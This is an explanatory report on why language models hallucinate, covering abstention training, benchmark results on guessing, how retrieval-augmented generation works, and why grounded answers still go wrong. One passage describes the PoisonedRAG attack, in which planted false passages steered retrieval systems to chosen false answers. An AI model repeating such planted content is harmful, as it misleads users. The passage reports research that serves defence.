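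For real bacteria, the models' ratings of their own knowledge were somewhat informative. GPT-4's ratings followed the number of Google results for each species fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.36 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, and GPT-4 for only 111. But caution had a drawback, because GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 replied "NA" for about twice as many real species as other models did.

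### Training models to abstain

Developers can act on these signals through post-training. The direct method is to fine-tune a model on conversations in which the right reply is "I don't know". Another is preference training, which shows the model pairs of replies and rewards it for choosing to abstain rather than hallucinate. Both need large sets of carefully chosen examples. *KARL* (2026) gives this as one reason why recent work has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the reward depends on the result.

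The usual training reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so training encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. A common procedure samples several replies to the same question, then adjusts the model's weights to make replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If a model produces one lucky right guess, five wrong guesses and two abstentions, the average reward is 1/8. The wrong guesses and the abstentions all score 0, so training makes both less likely. *KARL* reports that standard training of this kind tends to increase a model's confidence, reduce abstention and make hallucination worse.

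A three-way reward changes this by scoring a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. The same eight replies then average −0.5, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely, while the wrong guesses become less likely. The right guess is still reinforced most strongly. This is the penalty rule with L = 1, applied during training instead of in an exam. *TIAR* (2026) credits a three-way reward that Wei and colleagues tested in 2025 with a 19.1% reduction in hallucination rates.

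The model can learn to abstain too often. If all eight replies are "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and none is above average, so comparing them produces no training signal to make the model try answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and proposes a fix.

Even without collapse, developers face a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. *KARL* finds that earlier methods with an explicit reward for abstaining reduce hallucinations, but also make models refuse questions they could have answered and lower their overall accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Across several models and datasets, the size of the abstention reward directly controlled the balance between accuracy and hallucination. Moderate rewards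 cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The two findings are compatible because a reward that is moderate for one model may be excessive for another with less knowledge. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tries to reduce the downside of each refusal by training models to follow it with a clarification.

### How often current models guess

At least one prominent leaderboard now rewards abstention, as Kalai and colleagues wanted, though it still gives more weight to accuracy. Artificial Analysis includes its recall test, AA-Omniscience, in its headline ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the test a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. For the original test, Jackson and colleagues drew 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software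 engineering. The test's net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident.

The results show that a model can gain knowledge without becoming more cautious. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model led the test on its release in late 2025 because of its higher accuracy. But when it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88% of the time, the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4.1 Opus had previously led with an accuracy of 36%, because it guessed much less. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 57%, but its 86% hallucination rate reduced its net score to 20, behind two models that got fewer questions right.

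The hallucination rate of OpenAI's next models first rose and then fell sharply. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Accuracy rose by 4 points between the two, so the extra caution did not reduce the number of right answers overall.

By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate that month than Claude Fable 5, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It attempted 93.4% of the questions, and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change.

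The harder version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, replaced the original in October 2026, so later scores can't be compared directly with these. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private so developers can't train on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, so memorised questions probably don't explain the ranking.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in accuracy, at 79%, with a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. A year earlier, Google's leading model had a rate of 88%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, which shows that a model can have a low rate without knowing much.

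The Artificial Analysis figures also imply that Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is at most about 65%. The three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings. With its hallucination rate of 4%, Carbon would have scored in that range if its accuracy were much above 65%. It therefore answers at least about 13 fewer questions in 100 correctly than Fable 5.2 does at its best. This could be because it has less knowledge or because it declines to answer more often.

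Which of the two is better depends on how heavily errors should be penalized. Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong, so with a penalty of 3 per error, its score would fall from 67 to 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A model with 50% accuracy and Carbon's hallucination rate would get 2% of all questions wrong and score 50 − 3 × 2 = 44.

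## How retrieval grounding works and how much it reduces false statements

A model that abstains avoids a false statement but leaves the user without an answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tries to supply one. Software searches for text that contains the fact and adds it to the model's context before the model writes its answer.

How much retrieval reduces false statements depends heavily on the task. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In the paper's own test of longer answers with citations, the best model with web search still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

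### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an airline wants its support chatbot to answer from the airline's policy pages. A customer writes: "My grandmother died and I've already booked my flight. Can I still get the bereavement discount?"

Before the customer asks anything, software splits the policy pages into passages, often of a few hundred words each. Short passages are easier to match to a specific question, but a cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. To reduce that risk, neighbouring passages often overlap by a sentence or two.

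An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is a neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, even when the texts share few words. The software stores the vectors in an index, which groups similar vectors together so that a search can skip most of the collection. With large indexes, engineers usually accept a small risk of missing the closest passage in exchange for a faster search.

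When the customer's message arrives, the system forms a query. It can use the message as it stands, but a follow-up such as "And for my brother?" means nothing alone, so a language model often rewrites the message as a complete question. The embedding model turns the query into a vector, q, and the software compares it with each candidate passage's vector, d. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

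cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The software computes the top half, q · d, by multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adding up the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

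The table uses invented vectors of only three numbers, with q = (2, 1, 0). For the first passage, the calculation is (2×4 + 1×2 + 0×1) / (√5 × √21) = 10/10.25 = 0.98.

| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Which relatives qualify for bereavement fares | (4, 2, 1) | 0.98 |
| Customers must request the bereavement fare before booking | (3, 3, 1) | 0.92 |
| Refunds for cancelled flights | (1, 3, 0) | 0.71 |
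| Baggage allowance | (0, 1, 3) | 0.14 |

The top passage is about bereavement and grandparents but doesn't answer the question. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that takes the query and a passage together and scores how well the passage answers the query. Here it should move the rule about booking to the top. Reranking a whole collection would be slow, so the reranker scores only the best few dozen candidates. Many systems run a keyword search alongside the vector search, because embeddings can miss exact strings such as a fare code.

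The software now builds the prompt by numbering the best passages, adding the customer's question, and telling the model to answer only from the passages and to give a passage number after each claim. The model writes that the customer had to request the discount before booking, and cites the passage with that rule. It generates the citation token by token, like the rest of the sentence. Nothing in the basic pipeline checks that the passage supports the claim, so some systems add a separate check.

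### The original formula

The term comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They expressed the probability of an answer y to a question x as

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over the passages z. The retriever supplies p(z|x), the weight it gives to a passage for this question. The generator, which is the language model, supplies p(y|x, z), the probability of the answer given both the question and that passage.

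In the airline example, suppose the retriever gives a weight of 0.7 to the rule about booking and 0.3 to the list of relatives. With the rule in its context, the model gives the correct "no" a probability of 0.9. With only the list, it gives "no" a probability of 0.2. The overall probability of "no" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Better retrieval would raise the 0.7, and a model that uses its context better would raise the 0.9.

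Summing over millions of passages would take too long, so Lewis and colleagues used only the few that the retriever ranked highest. They also trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions, which gave more weight to passages that led to right answers. Most current systems instead put several passages into a single prompt for the model to process together, without calculating the sum. The formula still describes the two steps involved, since a correct answer depends on both finding the right passage and using it properly.

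### When the model controls the search

A pipeline that searches once has trouble with questions that need two steps. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that identifies a drug only by its number in DrugBank, an online drug database, and asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave it orphan designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases. The agency's page probably names the drug but omits the DrugBank number, so a search on the full question could easily miss the page.

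In agentic search, the model decides when to search, what to search for, which results to open and when to stop. It could look up the database number to learn the drug's name, search for that name with the words "orphan designation", then open the agency's page and read the date (October). The model can't write the second query in advance because it needs the drug's name from the first.

This is the agent loop with a search engine as the main tool. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a sequence of decisions. At step t, the model chooses an action, a_t, with a probability π(a_t | M_t) that depends on its working memory, M_t. This memory holds the user's question and everything found or concluded so far. The loop ends when the model chooses to stop or reaches a fixed maximum number of steps, T. The model then generates the final answer, y = G(M_T), from what is in memory.

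According to Mishra and colleagues, agentic search addresses several weaknesses of the fixed pipeline, which can't correct a poor first search or retrieve missing information halfway through an answer. A fixed pipeline also retrieves documents for questions that don't need any, which can make the answers worse.

More searching does not guarantee better answers. Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models the same search engine, and the models averaged 3.2 to 4.7 searches per question. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, at 83.8%, with an average of 3.4 searches. The older o4-mini averaged 4.7 searches and got 66.2% right.

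Developers can also use code to control when a system searches. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answers from memory. The system splits the answer into claims and scores its confidence in them. If the score reaches a threshold, for example 70, the user gets the answer without a search. Otherwise, the system searches trusted archives on the subject and then, if necessary, the open web. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks the claims against the remaining documents. If both searches fail, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

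Haque and colleagues tested the system on 650 questions from five benchmarks, using a larger model to compare its answers with the small model's unaided ones. The system's win rate was highest on questions about who held a role between two dates, at 83.7%, and was 78.0% on numerical facts. These rates show how often its answers were judged better, but they don't measure how many statements were false. The system also checked claims and allowed the model to give up, so the results can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

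Haque and colleagues found that when a question rested on a false premise, the system often made unfounded claims instead of rejecting the premise. They suggest checking whether a question is answerable before retrieving anything. The early exit is also risky because a model that is confident in a wrong first answer never runs the search.

### Why retrieval should reduce errors

The singleton theorem concerns a base model that has to produce facts from its weights. If a person's birthday appeared at most once in the training data, the model has little information to recall it from. If a document in the context states the birthday, the model can read it instead, which is much easier.

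Retrieval also lets a system use information newer than its training data. If the airline changes its bereavement policy, it can edit the page and update the index the same day without retraining the model. Because the answer points to a passage, the customer or a lawyer can check it. When a model answers from parametric knowledge, there is no retrieved passage to check, and a citation it recalls may itself be false.

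### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA results show most clearly how much search can help with short questions. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly from memory and 44% wrongly. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on the same benchmark for GPT-5-thinking with web search. The difference is very large, but search may not account for all of it because the two tests used different settings. Scores also have little room to improve, because an estimated 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong.

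Google's FACTS suite is broader, with four parts: questions answered from memory ("Parametric"), questions answered with a search tool ("Search"), long answers based on a supplied document ("Grounding") and questions about images ("Multimodal"). The overall score is the average of the four. Google DeepMind (2025) launched the suite in December 2025 with Kaggle, a data-science platform that runs the tests. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. Newer models have since superseded all three.

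The next table compares the memory and search parts for four of the launch models. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and abstentions, so it includes a few answers that the grader could not classify.

| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
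| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5's error rate was 55.5% in the memory part and 9.9% in the search part, but the two parts use different questions, so the gap reflects both the effect of search and the difference between the question sets. For the memory part, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,104 questions of interest to many users, with answers in Wikipedia, and kept only those that five open models had all failed without search. For the search part, they assembled 1,884 mostly multi-step questions from four sources and removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.

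About half of the questions in the search part are two-step questions made from Wikipedia. Before the final filtering, Cheng and colleagues tested these questions on the Gemini models available at the time, which answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. The gain was modest, and those models are now old.

Without a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed every question in the final set. With search, it answered 60.0% of them correctly. This comparison overstates the benefit of search, because the model would probably have answered some of those questions correctly on a second try from memory. The filter also removed every question the model had answered correctly without search, so the comparison can't show how often search turns a right answer into a wrong one. Still, luck on a second attempt is unlikely to account for most of the 60%.

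Google's models took the top two places in a Google benchmark, and Gemini models also graded the memory and search answers. For the memory part, Cheng and colleagues compared their Gemini grader with a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and both produced the same ranking. Human annotators checked the reference answers. The filters may even have put Google's models at a disadvantage, since they removed questions that some Gemini models could answer.

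Long answers can still be unreliable when the model is given the right document. On the Grounding part, where each prompt includes the source text, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at launch, 74.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 20 points on the search questions. Finding a fact and staying faithful to a document seem to be partly separate skills.

### HalluHard: longer answers with citations

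Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026 to test models on longer work. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The questions on research papers are split evenly between papers with 5 to 30 citations and papers with more than 1,000. The researchers chose papers and guidelines old enough that they could have been in the models' training data.

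Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question, and then a second model, playing the user, reads the conversation and writes two natural follow-up questions, one at a time. Except for the programming questions, each prompt includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

A judging system then checks the answers in four steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims together with their citations. The researchers sampled five claims from each answer.
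2. A planner searches the web for evidence, for up to five rounds with five results each, and stops early if it has enough.
3. The system downloads full texts, including PDFs, splits them into blocks and uses an embedding model to pick the most relevant 1,500 words or so. This is the same kind of retrieval as in the airline example.
4. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it fully supports the claim.

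A claim is a hallucination if it fails either check. Fan and colleagues call the two kinds of error reference failures and content-grounding failures. Partial support counts as a failure, but a model's admission that it would need to look something up does not. In their example of a content-grounding failure, a model cites the SimpleQA paper, which exists, but says that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper says that the benchmark's answers should not change over time.

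The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of extracted claims that the system could verify. For programming, the judge assesses the whole response instead, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same answer. The response counts as one hallucination if it tries to install or import something that does not exist or calls a non-existent function, however many such errors it contains.

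To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. The judge was therefore less reliable at deciding whether a source supported a claim, and small differences between models deserve little weight.

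Fan and colleagues ran two leading models both with and without web search:

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
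| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, search halved the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. These averages mix a rate per claim with a rate per response. Excluding programming, search lowered the rate from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

The rates without search are high partly because the models in HalluHard had to give exact sources from memory for niche facts, which few people could do either. In ordinary conversation, fewer claims need a citation and more of them concern well-known subjects. On LongFact, a benchmark of long answers on well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of only about 1% without browsing. Search can't improve much on that, so readers should not expect reductions as large as those in HalluHard in everyday use.

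The table also shows slight increases in error rates with search for Opus on programming and GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases. Neither is good evidence that search did harm. The programming rates come from 600 responses each, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of three points. The legal rates moved by even less, and they also vary with reasoning effort. GPT-5.2's rate on the legal questions was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. It is safer to conclude that search brought no measurable benefit in these two cases. Most of Opus's increase in programming errors came from questions about Elixir, a less common language, where its rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%.

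### Real sources, unsupported claims

Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making claims match their sources. The next table breaks down the results for research questions. The last row is the overall hallucination rate minus reference failures, which leaves claims whose cited source is correctly identified but doesn't support them.

| Failure | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
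|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content-grounding failure | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Correct source, unsupported claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

Reference failures fell by about four-fifths in both models. Content-grounding failures fell by 65% for Opus but only 30% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Part of even that decline follows from the drop in reference failures, because a non-existent paper cannot support a claim. In the last row, GPT-5.2-thinking barely improves. With search, nearly all its sources were real, but it still misreported or went beyond them in almost half of its claims.

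Citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support may, in one respect, be worse for the reader than inventing a reference. A quick search for the title will expose an invented reference. But a real paper with a plausible title looks like proof, and someone has to read it to find the error.

The difference between the two models may partly reflect the sources they used. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cited far more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often found research papers. Many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. GPT may therefore have cited better sources that it had not fully read.

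In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve text from the companies' own curated databases. Some providers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but each still hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

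Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from that study. HalluHard's legal hallucination rates with search, 33.0% and 35.6%, are close to the upper end of the earlier study's range, but they are measured per claim and the earlier rates per query. The figures therefore don't show whether general models with web search now do better or worse than the specialised tools did. Both studies show that a trustworthy collection of documents is not enough to prevent false statements.

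### Obscure facts and repeated errors

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions to find out when models guess and when they abstain. Some were about obscure but real things, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a work by the artist Abir Karmakar, or who wrote a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording but were about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented.

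The models hallucinated more often about the obscure items than about the invented ones, where they abstained more often. The researchers suggest that this is because a guess about an obscure item has some chance of being right, since the item, unlike an invented one, has left some trace in the training data. This fits the finding that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name can suppress the default refusal even when the model lacks the fact.

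Retrieval can help with the obscure facts that models often guess at, because those facts are recorded in documents that a search could find. It helps less with questions about things that don't exist. A search for an invented artwork can at best return nothing relevant, and the model must still treat that as a reason to abstain.

In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates tended to rise from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the conversation history, which stays in the context and includes the model's earlier mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (20%) in later turns. GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 12.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4%.

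These counts come from models without web search, and they show that copying can't be the whole explanation, at least for Opus. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for more detail, where the models were weakest. The trend was the opposite in programming, where conversations usually began with a broad request and narrowed to fixing a single function, which gave the models less opportunity to make things up.

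### Models from late 2026

The models in HalluHard date from 2025, and newer ones are better at finding information. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find on the web. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 87.4%. These agents find the answer to about nine in ten very difficult questions, though the score does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. Newer models have since replaced most of these four.

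The same post gives hallucination rates from an internal test, but they have little bearing on retrieval because the test appears to measure false claims a model makes about its own abilities. The post says that GPT-6 Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make such claims, which matches the ratio between the rates it first listed, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them again. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

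BrowseComp is closer to SimpleQA than to HalluHard because it grades a short final answer. A model can score well by finding the right date or name, even if its sources do not support the claims around it. HalluHard found this weakness in GPT-5.2-thinking even with search. The model's sources were real, but they failed to support almost half of its claims.

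## Why answers based on retrieved text can still be false

An answer based on retrieved text can go wrong at six points, from the search to the final wording. An invented source helps to tell them apart:

> According to Harwick Museum's annual report for 2024, the museum had 41,000 visitors that year, up from 38,000 in 2023. The director, Anna Lind, said the new café may have helped. Her deputy, Paul Reyes, credited free entry on Sundays.

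| What goes wrong | Question | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns the 2023 report instead | How many people visited in 2024? | The museum had 38,000 visitors in 2024. |
| The report is relevant but lacks the answer | How many people came on Sundays? | About 12,000 people came on Sundays. |
| The report is wrong, because a faulty door counter added 5,000 people | How many people visited in 2024? | The museum had 41,000 visitors in 2024. |
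| The model remembers a former director | Who runs the museum? | Carl Moss is the director. |
| The report is one of several hundred in the context | How many people visited the Harwick Boat Museum (which does not exist)? | The Boat Museum had 9,500 visitors. |
| The model reads the right text but misreports it | Why did visitor numbers rise? | Lind said that the café and free Sundays caused the rise. |

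### The search finds the wrong passage

Two annual reports from the same museum share most of their words, so an embedding model gives them similar vectors and the search can easily rank the wrong year's report first. Similarly, when two people have the same name, the search can return text about the wrong one. If a pipeline searches only once, the text it retrieves depends entirely on the user's first query. Mishra and colleagues point out that this query is often underspecified.

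*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the text supplied to a model was enough to answer the question. For HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the five highest-ranked passages retrieved were enough for only about 44% of the questions. For FreshQA, where people had picked the web pages by hand, the figure was 77%. Allowing 10,000 tokens of text instead of 6,000 made almost no difference. The study did not try to optimise the search, so a well-tuned system should do better than 44%.

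Reranking is the usual first remedy, and repeated searches can supplement it. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a Google system in which one agent reads the retrieved passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing and requests another search. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the agent requests a search for "rashes" or "adverse events".

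The system was tested on 824 questions, many needing several steps, with a collection of 2,676 PDF documents. When three other collections were added as distractors, it still answered 90.1% of the questions correctly, nearly as many as before. Across factuality tests, its reported accuracy gains were up to 34% over a standard pipeline that already included a reranker.

These are Google's results for its own product, and the 90.1% does not show how many of the remaining answers were false rather than abstentions. The distracting collections were also unrelated to the questions. Choosing the right one of four unrelated collections is probably easier than choosing between the 2023 and 2024 reports of one museum.

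### The passage is relevant but insufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if there is a plausible answer given the information in the context. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for answering where Bob was born. Adding that all her children were born in New York makes the context sufficient.

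A passage can be highly relevant to a question without containing the information needed to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

People labelled the contexts of 115 difficult questions by hand as sufficient or insufficient. Joren and colleagues then compared how five models from 2024 answered the two groups:

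| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All five models made more errors when the context was insufficient, but the increase ranged from under 2 percentage points to over 33. The two groups contain only 63 and 52 questions, so one answer changes a group's error rate by about two percentage points.

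This comparison doesn't show whether an inadequate passage is worse than no passage. Rashtchian and Juan's 2025 article reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first figure appears to cover the whole question set, and the second only the questions whose context was insufficient, which are probably harder.

Retrieved text can also make models abstain less often. When Joren and colleagues added it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's hardly changed. A model should abstain less when the retrieved text contains the answer, but these models also answered many questions when it did not. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident.

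Retrieval can also reduce wrong answers, as it did for the small model Mistral 7B. Its share of wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotpotQA, and from 63.6% to 59.4% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. Mistral already guessed at most questions without documents, so retrieval could not make it guess much more often. A poor passage is more dangerous for a model that would otherwise abstain, because the model may give a wrong answer instead.

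Making the system abstain whenever a checker judges the context insufficient would prevent some false answers, but it would also discard correct ones. Such a checker is feasible, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. But the leading models also answered 35% to 62% of benchmark questions correctly with insufficient context. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied a missing link from its weights.

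Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict hallucinations from the checker's verdict and the language model's confidence. The system answers only when the predicted risk is below a limit set by its operator. Among the questions it answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference in one test, Gemma on MuSiQue.

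Fine-tuning Mistral on 2,000 examples, 400 of them with the answer replaced by "I don't know", worked less well. On MuSiQue, the model's wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%, and its abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2%. The training was unstable and covered only one small model, so the result does not rule out better methods.

### The source is false, outdated or satirical

A sufficiency check can't detect that a source is false. Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient even if the answer in it is wrong, because a system in use has no correct answer to compare it with. The Harwick report would pass the check despite the faulty door counter.

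Some sources were accurate when written but are now out of date. One FreshQA question asks how many food allergens require labelling in the United States. According to Rashtchian and Juan, the answer is nine, because sesame joined the list in 2023, but a model that retrieves an older page may answer eight.

Other retrieved sources were never meant seriously. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, recommended eating at least one small rock a day. The advice came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Few serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, so the search had little else to find. In response, Google limited the use of satire and posts by ordinary users in these summaries.

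*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether false passages planted in a searchable collection could make systems give false answers. For each target question, the researchers chose a false answer and had a language model write passages that supported it. In one version, they put the question at the start of each passage so that the search would rank the passage highly. They added five passages per question to a collection of millions of texts. The systems gave the chosen false answer about 90% of the time. Defences such as rewording the question or retrieving more passages did not reliably stop the attack.

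The experiment is close to a worst case, because the attackers wrote each passage to match a known question. Ordinary misinformation, including false text from other language models, usually matches a question less closely. But the experiment still shows that a large collection of true documents gives little protection if the search selects a few false ones.

### Memory and source disagree

If Anna Lind became director only recently, the model's training data may mention Carl Moss far more often. The model's answer may then follow either what it learned in training or the report.

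In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same kind, so that the passage contradicted what models had learned in training. The models of the time often still gave the original answer. After they were also trained on altered passages, they gave the answer in the passage much more often.

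Later chatbots were more likely to accept a document if it was convincing. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first recorded what a model answered from memory, then gave it a passage that contradicted the answer. Some passages were existing texts with a name swapped, and others were coherent accounts written by a language model. The models tended to accept the coherent accounts but were more likely to reject the passages with swapped names. When the context contained evidence for both answers, they favoured the one that matched their memory.

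In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) changed figures, names and dates in correct documents by varying amounts. Models were less likely to adopt a changed value the further it was from the truth, and more likely to adopt one if they had been unsure of their own answer. Models are therefore more likely to reject a drug dose that is a hundred times too high than one that is slightly wrong, and readers are also less likely to notice the small error.

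One remedy in *ClashEval* compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. This improved accuracy, but the model also ignored correct documents more often. Training on altered passages has the opposite drawback, because a model trained to favour the document over its memory will also do so when the document is wrong. The better choice depends on whether the model's memory or the document collection is more reliable. An airline would want its chatbot to follow its current policy pages, but a system that reads the open web should give less weight to what it retrieves.

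### The context is long

Adding more documents makes the context more likely to contain the right passage, but also adds text that the model can confuse with that passage. Mishra and colleagues describe a related problem called "lost in the middle", in which models overlook information in the middle of a long input.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) measured the effect of length with a benchmark called RIKER. Software fills a database with invented people, companies and facts, then uses templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database is the answer key, so scoring requires no human or AI judge. Because the facts are invented, a model can't have learned them in training.

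Each model received a whole collection in its context, with no search step. The collections contained 110 documents at 32,000 tokens (32K), 369 at 128K and 637 at 200K. Roig ran each set of questions eight times per model and separated two abilities:

- Grounding is the share of right answers to questions that a single document answers, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease.
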